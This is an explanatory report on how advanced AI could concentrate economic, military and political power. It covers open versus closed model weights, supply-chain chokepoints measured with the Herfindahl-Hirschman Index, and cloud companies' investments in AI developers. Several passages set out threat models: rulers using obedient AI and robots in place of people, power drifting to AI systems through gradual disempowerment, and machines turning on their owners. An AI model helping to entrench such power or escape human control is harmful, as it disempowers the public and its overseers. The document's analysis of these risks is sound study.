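# AI, dual-use technology and the concentration of economic, military and biomedical power

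## What concentrated power means and how AI could produce it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is expensive to build, and few organisations build it. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in those two countries also develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so most of the world depends on AI that it could not build or inspect.

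Researchers in AI governance disagree about how much the concentration of power through AI matters. Some fear that whoever controls the best systems could gain lasting economic, military or political power over everyone else. Others fear that powerful systems will spread so widely that criminals and terrorists get them. Many people hold both fears, but the obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse.

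### Power and its concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Resistance is important to this definition. A company achieves something by inventing a drug, but it has power over people if it can decide who gets the drug despite the objections of patients and governments. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls these two kinds of power "power-to" and "power-over". According to the post, the two diverge somewhat in economic life but largely converge in military and political life, where one side's gain tends to be another's loss.

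Power concentration is a shift of power to fewer actors. It comes in degrees, and the world is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But power could still become much more concentrated, since no single company earns as much as 1% of the world's output.

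Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI must help one actor or a small group gain power. Second, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether by taking over political institutions, controlling what people earn, coercing them or shaping what they know. Third, the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very profitable AI monopoly may meet only the first condition, and a government that uses AI to jail its opponents but falls two years later does not meet the third.

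Other definitions are much broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counts any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, especially among those who own or have access to powerful systems, that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. Much of today's AI industry might meet that definition, although nothing so far qualifies as extreme under the stricter one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a test for the third condition, under which people who hand decisions to AI systems have not permanently lost power as long as they keep real decision rights, can replace the systems and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

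### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, or both beneficial and harmful ones. These uses are particularly hard to separate in general-purpose AI because they require the same skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of coding, where a system that writes working software can also help to write malware. Similarly, a system that finds security holes in a hospital's network could help the hospital's staff fix them or help extortionists break in.

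In biology, too, a developer cannot easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep all of the useful knowledge, though it can try to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

### What there is to own

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Training data* means the text, images, code and other examples a model learns from.

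Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model's neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. These are often called "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the name usually overstates how open they are. Most of these developers withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it.

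Ownership of each of these things gives its holder different powers:

| What someone owns | Use and sell | Refuse | Change | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Train and run models, or rent out capacity | Turn a customer away | Move chips from one job to another | Cut off a customer |
| Training data | Train on it, or license copies | Decline to license it | Add, filter or correct examples | Difficult once a buyer has trained a model on it |
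| Closed weights | Run the model, or sell access to it | Block a user or a country | Update the model for every user at once | Close accounts or retire the model |
| Open weights | Run the model or sell services around it, as anyone else can | Nobody who can download a copy | Publish a new version, which others may ignore | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

The last column matters most. Tse, Galeev and colleagues stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. After release, the developer can no longer choose users, watch for abuse or roll back a mistake. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped produce the framework, releases open models itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the drawbacks. Licences do not restore much of that control. Özcan and colleagues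 cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

Compute is a much better means of control. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and that very few firms make the chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the properties that let a government regulate compute also let its owners keep others from using it.

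This control is incomplete. Through "distillation", a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Others can therefore copy some of a model's abilities even if the company that built it guards the weights carefully. But people who download the largest open models for free still depend on the owners of hardware, because those models need substantial compute to run.

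### How AI could shift power

Stead and Hobbs describe three main routes by which AI could give a few actors a disproportionate advantage.

**Unequal access to models.** One company or country might have a much better model than anyone else and keep it to itself. Its lead could grow slowly, or quickly if AI begins to improve AI faster than rivals can follow. Someone could also suddenly take control of a model by hacking it or by legal or physical force. Even a temporary lead could matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leader might use it to file vast numbers of patents or shape regulation in its own favour. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models. For this route to concentrate power, the lead must grow faster than others can copy it, or its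 holder must turn it into a more lasting advantage before they catch up.

**Unequal access to hardware.** A good model is of little use to someone who cannot run it at scale, and a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips and the supply of cloud computing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this advantage can grow, as compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' money pays for more data centres. A country that depends on someone else's hardware can also be threatened with losing access to it, which the United Nations panel calls the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

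AI can concentrate power even when everyone has access to it, because some people can do more with it than others. If everyone could use the same model at the same price, a government with a large police force could still do things with it that a dissident could not. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance, a saving worth most to a state that already wants to watch its citizens. Similarly, a developer might let everyone use its systems and still capture nearly all the profit. Publishing model weights does little to prevent this, because the advantage comes from what people had before they got the AI.

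### When rulers no longer need people

The three routes explain how someone might gain power, but not why they would keep it even though empires and monopolies have often lost theirs. One answer in this literature is that rulers and owners have always needed other people, and AI might end that need.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could concentrate power through the economy. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their work. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up around 70%. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and strikes achieve nothing because nobody needs the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to represent its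 citizens or keep them healthy.

A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can lose the paperwork for an unlawful order. A ruler who expects widespread refusal may never give the order, so this check doesn't require many people to be heroic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who replaces such people with drones and robots designed to obey, and who can then suppress any uprising. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to a leader's inner circle. Heads of state have relied on generals and senior officials who could remove them, and chief executives have relied on boards and colleagues, but loyal AI systems could let leaders manage without these people.

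Unlike most of the others, Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody has to plot anything. Firms and governments replace people because competitors do, and much of the resulting power may end up with AI systems, with no small group of humans in charge.

The evidence for this argument has to come from analogy, because no state has ever run without human labour. The LessWrong post points to countries that live on oil money, which depend less on taxing their people and usually have poor political records. This supports the worry only partly, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them. The argument depends on whether courts, elections and a free press can restrain a government that no longer needs its people, or whether they have only ever worked because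 people could withhold something the government needed, such as labour or taxes.

80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but it also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI that improves AI might give its developers only a small lead. Electorates and existing elites will fight to keep their power, if they can tell what is happening. A would-be dictator may hesitate to rely on an army of machines that could turn on him.

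### The access dilemma

Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. If it publishes the weights, hospitals and water companies can find and repair flaws in their systems, but attackers can use the model to find the same flaws, and nobody can take the weights back. If the developer instead gives the model only to users it has approved, an arrangement known as trusted access, fewer attackers will have it. But the developer, or a government that instructs it, then decides which hospitals and which countries can protect themselves first.

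Restricting access to a dual-use capability reduces the risk of misuse but gives more power to whoever grants access. The balance between these risks varies by model. The Singapore Consensus says that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed, and others might pose major risks either way.

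Keeping a model closed does not make it completely safe. The United Nations panel rates closed developers' ability to limit misuse as the highest available "but currently insufficient". 80,000 Hours accepts that a monopoly on dangerous capabilities would lower the risk of catastrophic misuse and that its holder could take more care over safety, but warns that competition for that monopoly might push rivals to take reckless risks.

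When it is unclear whether to release a closed model openly, the case for waiting seems decisive, because the model can be released later but can never be withdrawn. But waiting keeps both options available only if the holder doesn't use the time to make its own position permanent, since entrenched power may be just as irreversible as a published file.

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers open models in tiers as evidence of safety accumulates. 80,000 Hours proposes another, in which the best capabilities are shared widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as legislatures and auditors, so that no one actor pulls far ahead. Both ideas seem better than leaving the choice to a single company, but whoever judges what is safe and who deserves trust gains some of the power in dispute.

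### Market share, market power and political power

Arguments about AI companies involve three separate claims: that a firm sells most of the chips, that it can charge what it likes, and that it can tell governments what to do. People often assume that the later claims follow from the earlier ones.

Market share is a firm's portion of sales, while market power is its ability to raise prices or impose worse terms without losing too many customers. A firm with 80% of sales may have little market power if buyers can switch quickly, and a small supplier may have a lot if it makes a part that nobody can replace. One participant in the study of 272 experts described how incumbents could turn a strong position into market power through exclusive supply deals, bundling and defensive lawsuits. Another took the weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, as fairly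 conclusive evidence about AI's economic impact. But that weight depends on what investors will pay for the companies' shares, and it does not show whether customers could switch to other suppliers.

Political power is the ability to get one's way in public decisions. Money can help buy it, but not reliably. The LessWrong post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources. Each can be converted into the others, but they are often surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous, and a government with no share of the chip market can still forbid a chipmaker to export. Showing that an AI company has political power therefore requires evidence of a decision that went its way despite resistance from others with a say in the matter, not just a count of its customers or profits.

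## How concentrated the AI supply chain is

The supply chain for AI models begins in mines and refineries and passes through chip factories and data centres. Some steps have dozens of competing suppliers, but others are *chokepoints*, with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. A company or government that controls a chokepoint can hold up every later step, so who might gain power from AI depends partly on where the chokepoints are and how long they last.

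### From minerals to models

The chain starts with refined minerals. Chips need silicon, while data centres and the grid that powers them need copper, graphite, cobalt and rare earths. Production is most concentrated for gallium, a metal whose compounds are used in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. Refiners recover traces of gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. China produced about 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration at each step of the chain by the economist Akimitsu (2026).

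Wafer makers slice purified silicon into thin discs, and chipmakers print circuits on these wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it.

Taiwan produces 92% of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do calculations. According to Stead and Hobbs, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips but rely mostly on TSMC to make them, so a customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's is still likely to depend on TSMC.

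A running model has to fetch billions of weights from memory quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this possible by stacking memory chips beside the processor. Three companies make all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of this work.

The result is an *accelerator*, a chip built for the vast numbers of simple calculations that AI requires. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of total AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. The two shares probably differ in part because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres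 and don't pay Nvidia's prices for them.

Accelerators are installed in data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out as cloud computing. Developers train and run models on them. Data centres also need electricity, and the problem there is more that nobody can add capacity quickly than that one supplier dominates. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. But a typical new power plant now waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008.

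### Putting the steps on one scale

Specialists usually measure these steps in different units, which makes it hard to say whether, for instance, memory is more concentrated than cobalt. Akimitsu puts most of them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the measure that US competition agencies use when they review mergers. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

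Squaring the market shares gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100.

In advanced packaging, TSMC's 90% share contributes 90² = 8,100 to the score. The other 10% belongs to smaller firms, which Akimitsu's source lumps together. Akimitsu counts them in the total but does not square their combined share, which assumes that each of them is tiny. The assumption makes little difference here, because the score would be only 8,200 if a single rival held the whole 10%. Any error from this assumption makes the published scores too low.

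The three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had about 57%, 22% and 21% of the market at the end of 2025. These shares add up to the whole market, so the score is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. For HBM that is about 2.4, fewer than the actual three because SK Hynix is so much larger than the others.

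Shares can change quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% in the second quarter of 2026, which lowers the score to about 3,900.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A market split equally among five firms would score 2,000, and one split among six would score 1,667. The department and the Federal Trade Commission lowered the threshold from 2,500 to 1,800 in 2023, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide, confirms that they still use the 2023 guidelines.

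The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it results in a score above 1,800 and raises the score by more than 100 points. Akimitsu mentions only the first condition. The rule concerns mergers, so ASML does not break it by having no competitors. The 1,800 figure is useful here only as a familiar point of comparison.

Akimitsu's main figures, from lowest to highest, are these:

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
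|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one provider | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, three firms together | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, SK Hynix | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93%, China | 8,649 |
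| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

In Akimitsu's figures, concentration is highest in chipmaking and mineral refining, where it is far higher than among companies that sell AI models. Akimitsu sees a clear rise in concentration from models back towards raw materials. That is broadly right, but the peak is at lithography, in the middle of the chain, and copper mining scores only 1,206, below cloud computing.

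The table also mixes two kinds of supplier, because Akimitsu uses firms' shares for memory and packaging but countries' shares for minerals. China may have many competing graphite processors, and a foreign buyer who dislikes one price could try another processor. Treating them as a single supplier makes sense only if the government can make them act together, as it can when exporters need its licence. TSMC's score of 8,100 therefore cannot simply be ranked against the identical score for rare earths, since the first describes a company's position and the second a government's potential position.

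### Testing the low scores for models and cloud

Akimitsu argues that public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. If so, people who worry about a few model developers dominating the economy are worrying about the wrong part of the industry. But the evidence for the low concentration scores is weaker than the evidence for the high ones.

The figure of about 1,150 for models comes from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and no other reached 16%. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably spread their business across more providers than most people do. The figures exclude anyone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and any bank that buys a model through its usual cloud company. OpenAI alone has around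 one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Akimitsu acknowledges that the 1,150 figure covers only one platform at one point in time.

Akimitsu's other score for models is lower still, at around 490. It is based on how many frontier models each organisation released in 2025, regardless of size or revenue. A model that almost nobody uses therefore counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users, and a company that releases six variants of one model counts six times as much as a company that releases only one.

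The problem with the cloud score is that it includes revenue from all cloud infrastructure, even for ordinary websites and databases, and leaves out chips that companies buy for their own use. Meta, for example, owns many AI chips but had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its data on chip ownership.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%, equal to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing how many operations each could perform at full speed, which doesn't exactly match their usefulness in practice. The estimates are uncertain because they draw on company disclosures, analysts' reports and the sizes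 of known data centres.

These two percentages are enough for a rough HHI. Google's 25% contributes 625 points, and the other four companies share 46%. If they split it equally, the total is about 1,150. If one of them nearly matches Google and another holds most of the rest of that 46%, the total could approach 1,700. Both figures assume that the remaining 29% is scattered among small owners. Ownership of AI chips therefore probably falls below the 1,800 line too, and it is much less concentrated than their manufacture. Akimitsu's ranking still holds under a better measure, at least for compute.

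Stead and Hobbs describe greater concentration, saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, since it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% between them.

A developer can have few suppliers to choose from even when chip ownership has a low concentration score. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, whoever uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A developer in their position that needs a million chips can't rent the ones Meta keeps for itself, or the share of Google's that Google's own researchers and products already use. It can rent only the spare capacity of a few very large owners, and nobody has published a concentration score for that market.

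Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the leading AI labs use. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These add up to around 6 million, while Google's holdings imply a world total of roughly 20 million. Most AI compute is therefore used outside these five labs, for purposes such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements or running other companies' models.

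If these five labs were the whole market for the most advanced models, their shares of compute would give an HHI of about 2,200. That figure leaves out all other developers, including every Chinese one, so it is too high for AI models in general, but it may be more accurate for the few most advanced systems. The model layer's HHI can be 490, 1,150 or 2,200, depending on whether one counts releases, requests on one platform or the largest labs' compute. Akimitsu's claim that the model layer is open to competition holds for people who want a good model at a fair price, but it is much less certain for anyone who wants to build the best one.

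Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, reach a similar ranking with a very different method. They gathered more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents and used a language model to extract who supplied, financed or worked with whom. They then calculated an HHI from each company's share of these relationships. On the 10,000-point scale, computing and hardware score 540, models 360 and data 260. These scores are not comparable with Akimitsu's, because a giant chip contract can count for no more than a small pilot project. The ranking is more informative than the scores, though the search began from 36 model developers and covers them best. The study also gives some idea of the market for training data, which Akimitsu does not measure.

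Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies enter. The best-connected tenth of companies have increased their share of relationships since 2023, but Cen and colleagues also report a rise in the reciprocal of the HHI, which by their own definition means a more even spread. Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership are better evidence of rising concentration, because they track a resource that a handful of firms are visibly accumulating.

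### Many firms, two countries

Model development looks dispersed when measured by firm but concentrated when measured by country. Suppose ten companies with equal market shares make all the world's models, and five are Chinese and five American. The HHI by company is 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below the threshold. Each country has half the market, so the HHI by country is 2 × 50² = 5,000.

The actual figures for 2025 are close to this. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, Chinese organisations released 79 (48%) and American ones 68 (41%). Those shares give a country-level score of about 4,040, compared with roughly 490 by organisation. The paper's conclusion gives a score above 5,000, but that is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026.

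The firm-level score is more useful to a business worried about high prices, because American companies compete with each other for customers. For a government worried about dependence on foreign technology, the country-level score is more useful, because one change in Washington or Beijing could affect every supplier there at once. However, that score overstates a state's power over open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

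Counting releases also makes the United States and China look nearly equal, although the United States has far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap. The United Nations panel's figure of 15% for China does not contradict this, because it covers only the 500 largest known clusters. The five American giants' 71% share alone puts the country-level concentration score for chip ownership at 5,041 or more. China leads in the number of models, so "concentrated" means something different for models than for the hardware that runs them.

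### High prices and missing supplies

An index describes how a market is divided. How much harm a supplier could do is another matter, and part of the answer depends on how much of a product's cost goes to the supplier's input. Akimitsu writes this cost share as

θ = p × x ÷ C

where p is the input's price, x is the amount that each product needs and C is the product's total cost. If the price of the input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by about θ times 1%.

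Suppose a device costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium, a cost share of 0.1%. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the manufacturer pays $10 for it and the device costs $1,009, an increase of 0.9% that few customers would notice. The increase would be smaller if the manufacturer found a way to use less gallium. But if the manufacturer cannot get any gallium and has no substitute, it cannot make the device at all, however much customers would pay.

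For inputs like this, the danger is that a supplier will refuse to sell, not that it will raise prices. Akimitsu thinks nearly all the minerals in AI hardware are of this kind, because most of a chip's value comes from its design and manufacture. This also explains why gallium might be more useful to a government than to a profit-seeking company. Selling it earns very little compared with the industries that need it, but withholding it could cause a lot of trouble.

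The same arithmetic also implies that manufacturers can protect themselves against a cut-off, though Akimitsu does not draw this out. If a tenfold rise in the price of gallium adds less than 1% to the cost of a device, its manufacturer can easily afford to buy from a new and inefficient refinery and to keep a large stock. A cut-off therefore becomes less dangerous with every year that buyers have to prepare.

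Memory makes up a substantial part of the cost of AI hardware. If it accounted for 20% of a server's cost, doubling its price would raise the total by 20%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from 2026 to 2028 on DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which includes the specialised high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Buyers of AI hardware ultimately pay a good part of that, so three firms whose product is a large share of the cost can extract a lot of money without refusing to supply anyone.

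Electricity falls between these cases. It is the largest running cost of a model, so its price matters to anyone who already owns the hardware, but it is a small share of the total cost once hardware is included. A company planning a data centre is likely to be worse off waiting five years for a grid connection than paying a high price for one.

### Whether concentration amounts to market power

The usual objection to scores like these is that market share is not the same as market power. Akimitsu accepts the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm may dominate because its product is better or cheaper, and that its customers may be powerful enough to bargain.

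Nvidia may have considerable power over small buyers but much less over its largest customers, even though its market share is the same in both cases. Its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, whose estimates also assume that these giant cloud companies pay less than the average buyer. Several of them design their own chips, and Google's alone provide the equivalent of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s. Such customers can credibly threaten to buy less from Nvidia, which a university or start-up can't do.

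Memory prices in 2026 suggest, if only roughly, that concentration is not the main influence on prices. Counterpoint Research's market shares for the second quarter give all DRAM an HHI of about 2,750, well below the 3,900 for HBM. Yet ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that prices of ordinary DRAM surged from the previous quarter, while HBM prices fell from a year earlier, partly because the existing generation of HBM got cheaper and the next one was late.

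This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentration on prices. The HBM market had become less concentrated over the year, as Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33%, and the added competition may have helped lower prices. The same report forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027. But the episode shows that demand and product cycles can affect prices more than a difference of over a thousand points on the index.

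Akimitsu replies that the objection applies mainly to markets defined too broadly. A national figure for "retail", for example, combines shops that do not compete. The steps in the AI supply chain are much narrower, and Akimitsu chose them because buyers have few or no ready substitutes. When customers need a company's product and cannot replace it, the company's market share is a sign of its power over them.

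This reply is convincing for lithography, because only ASML sells EUV machines, but it is weaker for packaging. Akimitsu measures TSMC's share of CoWoS, which is TSMC's name for its own technology, so the definition of the market partly guarantees a high score. Intel and Samsung offer other ways to join logic and memory. Moving a design to one of them may be slow and costly, and TSMC does have a lead, but a score of 8,100 probably overstates how dependent its customers are.

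The supply of minerals is concentrated in the short term, but could become less so if buyers have time to develop other sources. Akimitsu compares each mineral's reserves with its mining and refining and finds that, wherever data exist, refining is the most concentrated of the three and reserves are the least. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, and it refines 79% of the cobalt with barely 1% of the ore. Its position depends on refineries it built, and other countries could build their own, though slowly. A new refinery needs a steady supply of ore and guaranteed customers, and established Chinese producers could cut their prices until it failed. Akimitsu therefore suggests that governments promise to buy the output or guarantee a minimum price.

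Gallium may be one of the easier cases, despite its score of 9,804. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, and discard nearly all the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan produced gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Since China began to restrict exports in 2023, companies have announced projects in six countries to recover gallium without new mines. China banned exports to the United States in 2024, but Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that it has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027.

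ASML scores only about 200 points more than Chinese gallium, but its position looks much more durable. A government can pay for equipment that extracts gallium from an existing refinery. Creating a second company able to build EUV machines would be far harder, because that takes many years of accumulated engineering and a network of specialised suppliers. If ASML refused to sell new machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they have, whereas manufacturers use up gallium and must keep buying it. Chipmakers would first be unable to expand, and existing production would suffer later, as machines wore out or needed parts and servicing that only ASML could provide.

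## Who finances, hosts and controls the leading AI companies

The companies that train AI models look much less concentrated than those that make AI chips, though the evidence is weak. Whether this lasts depends largely on the cost of keeping up with the leaders. Few developers can cover that cost from their own sales, so much of the money has come from cloud companies that also build competing models.

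### Why model development may favour a few firms

A developer spends a great deal on a model before anyone uses it, and comparatively little on each request afterwards. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe this as a classic case of economies of scale, in which each unit costs a firm less the more it sells:

average cost = F/q + c

Here F is the fixed cost of building the model, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of producing one more unit.

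Suppose two firms each spend $10 billion developing a model and $1 on every unit of work it does. If one firm sells 10 billion units, its average cost is $2 per unit. If the other sells 1 billion, its average cost is $11. At a price of $3, the larger firm makes $10 billion, enough to pay for its next model, and the smaller one loses $8 billion.

The large firm's advantage shrinks if running the model is expensive. If c were $10, the two firms' average costs would be $11 and $20, so the small firm's would be less than double the large one's. Answering requests takes chips and electricity, so AI developers probably gain less from scale than sellers of ordinary software, who can copy a program almost for free.

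Korinek and Vipra also describe economies of scope. One model can check computer code, edit a letter and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the fixed cost over many markets, whereas a company that trains a model only for lawyers has to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

As models get more expensive to develop, the market may support fewer developers. Suppose customers will pay $60 billion more for AI than it costs to run, which covers the fixed costs of six firms that each spend $10 billion. If a competitive model later costs $30 billion and that surplus only doubles to $120 billion, the market can support four firms. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. At that rate, the market would also have to triple every year to support the same number of firms.

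The market may be growing that fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considers the quarter disappointing, but at that rate revenue would more than quadruple in a year. One company's sales are only a rough guide to the whole market, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

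Besides needing money, newcomers struggle to hire leading researchers, who want to work where they have enough compute for ambitious experiments and can learn from their peers. A new company therefore has to pay extra to lure them away. Universities have trouble training replacements because so many of their researchers leave. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

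Data is getting harder to collect too. By 2024, 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used to gather text. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms and withhold it from others. Developers can replace some human writing with text that models generate, but this takes more compute, so companies that already have plenty of compute benefit most.

The developer of a popular model also gets data about what users want, which it can use to improve the next model. This feedback is probably weaker than people often assume. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that if each extra batch of data helps less than the last, a company that is behind can gain more from new users than the leader.

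They take more seriously the feedback that comes from AI helping to build its successors. AI systems now do a lot of programming, so a developer with a better internal model can build the next one faster. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could pull further ahead with every generation. Anthropic seems to agree. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing for a stock market listing, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The larger this effect is, the less reassuring the narrow gaps between today's models are.

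### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

The most detailed account of how cloud companies finance developers is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, used a legal power to demand documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also compiled the amounts that news outlets and the companies had made public by January 2025:

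| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as payment for computing. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that has promised to spend $4 billion on its servers, it gets a stake in the developer and a large customer for only the cost of supplying the computing. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled its investments and its cloud contracts, but internal documents from several companies suggested that those companies saw the two as linked.

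The arrangement also limits the investor's potential losses. In an internal document, one cloud company noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner could not pay.

Besides shares and sales, the investors got information from their partners. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a way to learn years in advance what equipment AI developers would need. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through the investor's cloud. All three cloud companies develop AI models themselves, as the FTC points out, so each was learning from a competitor.

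Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft could carry on alone if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

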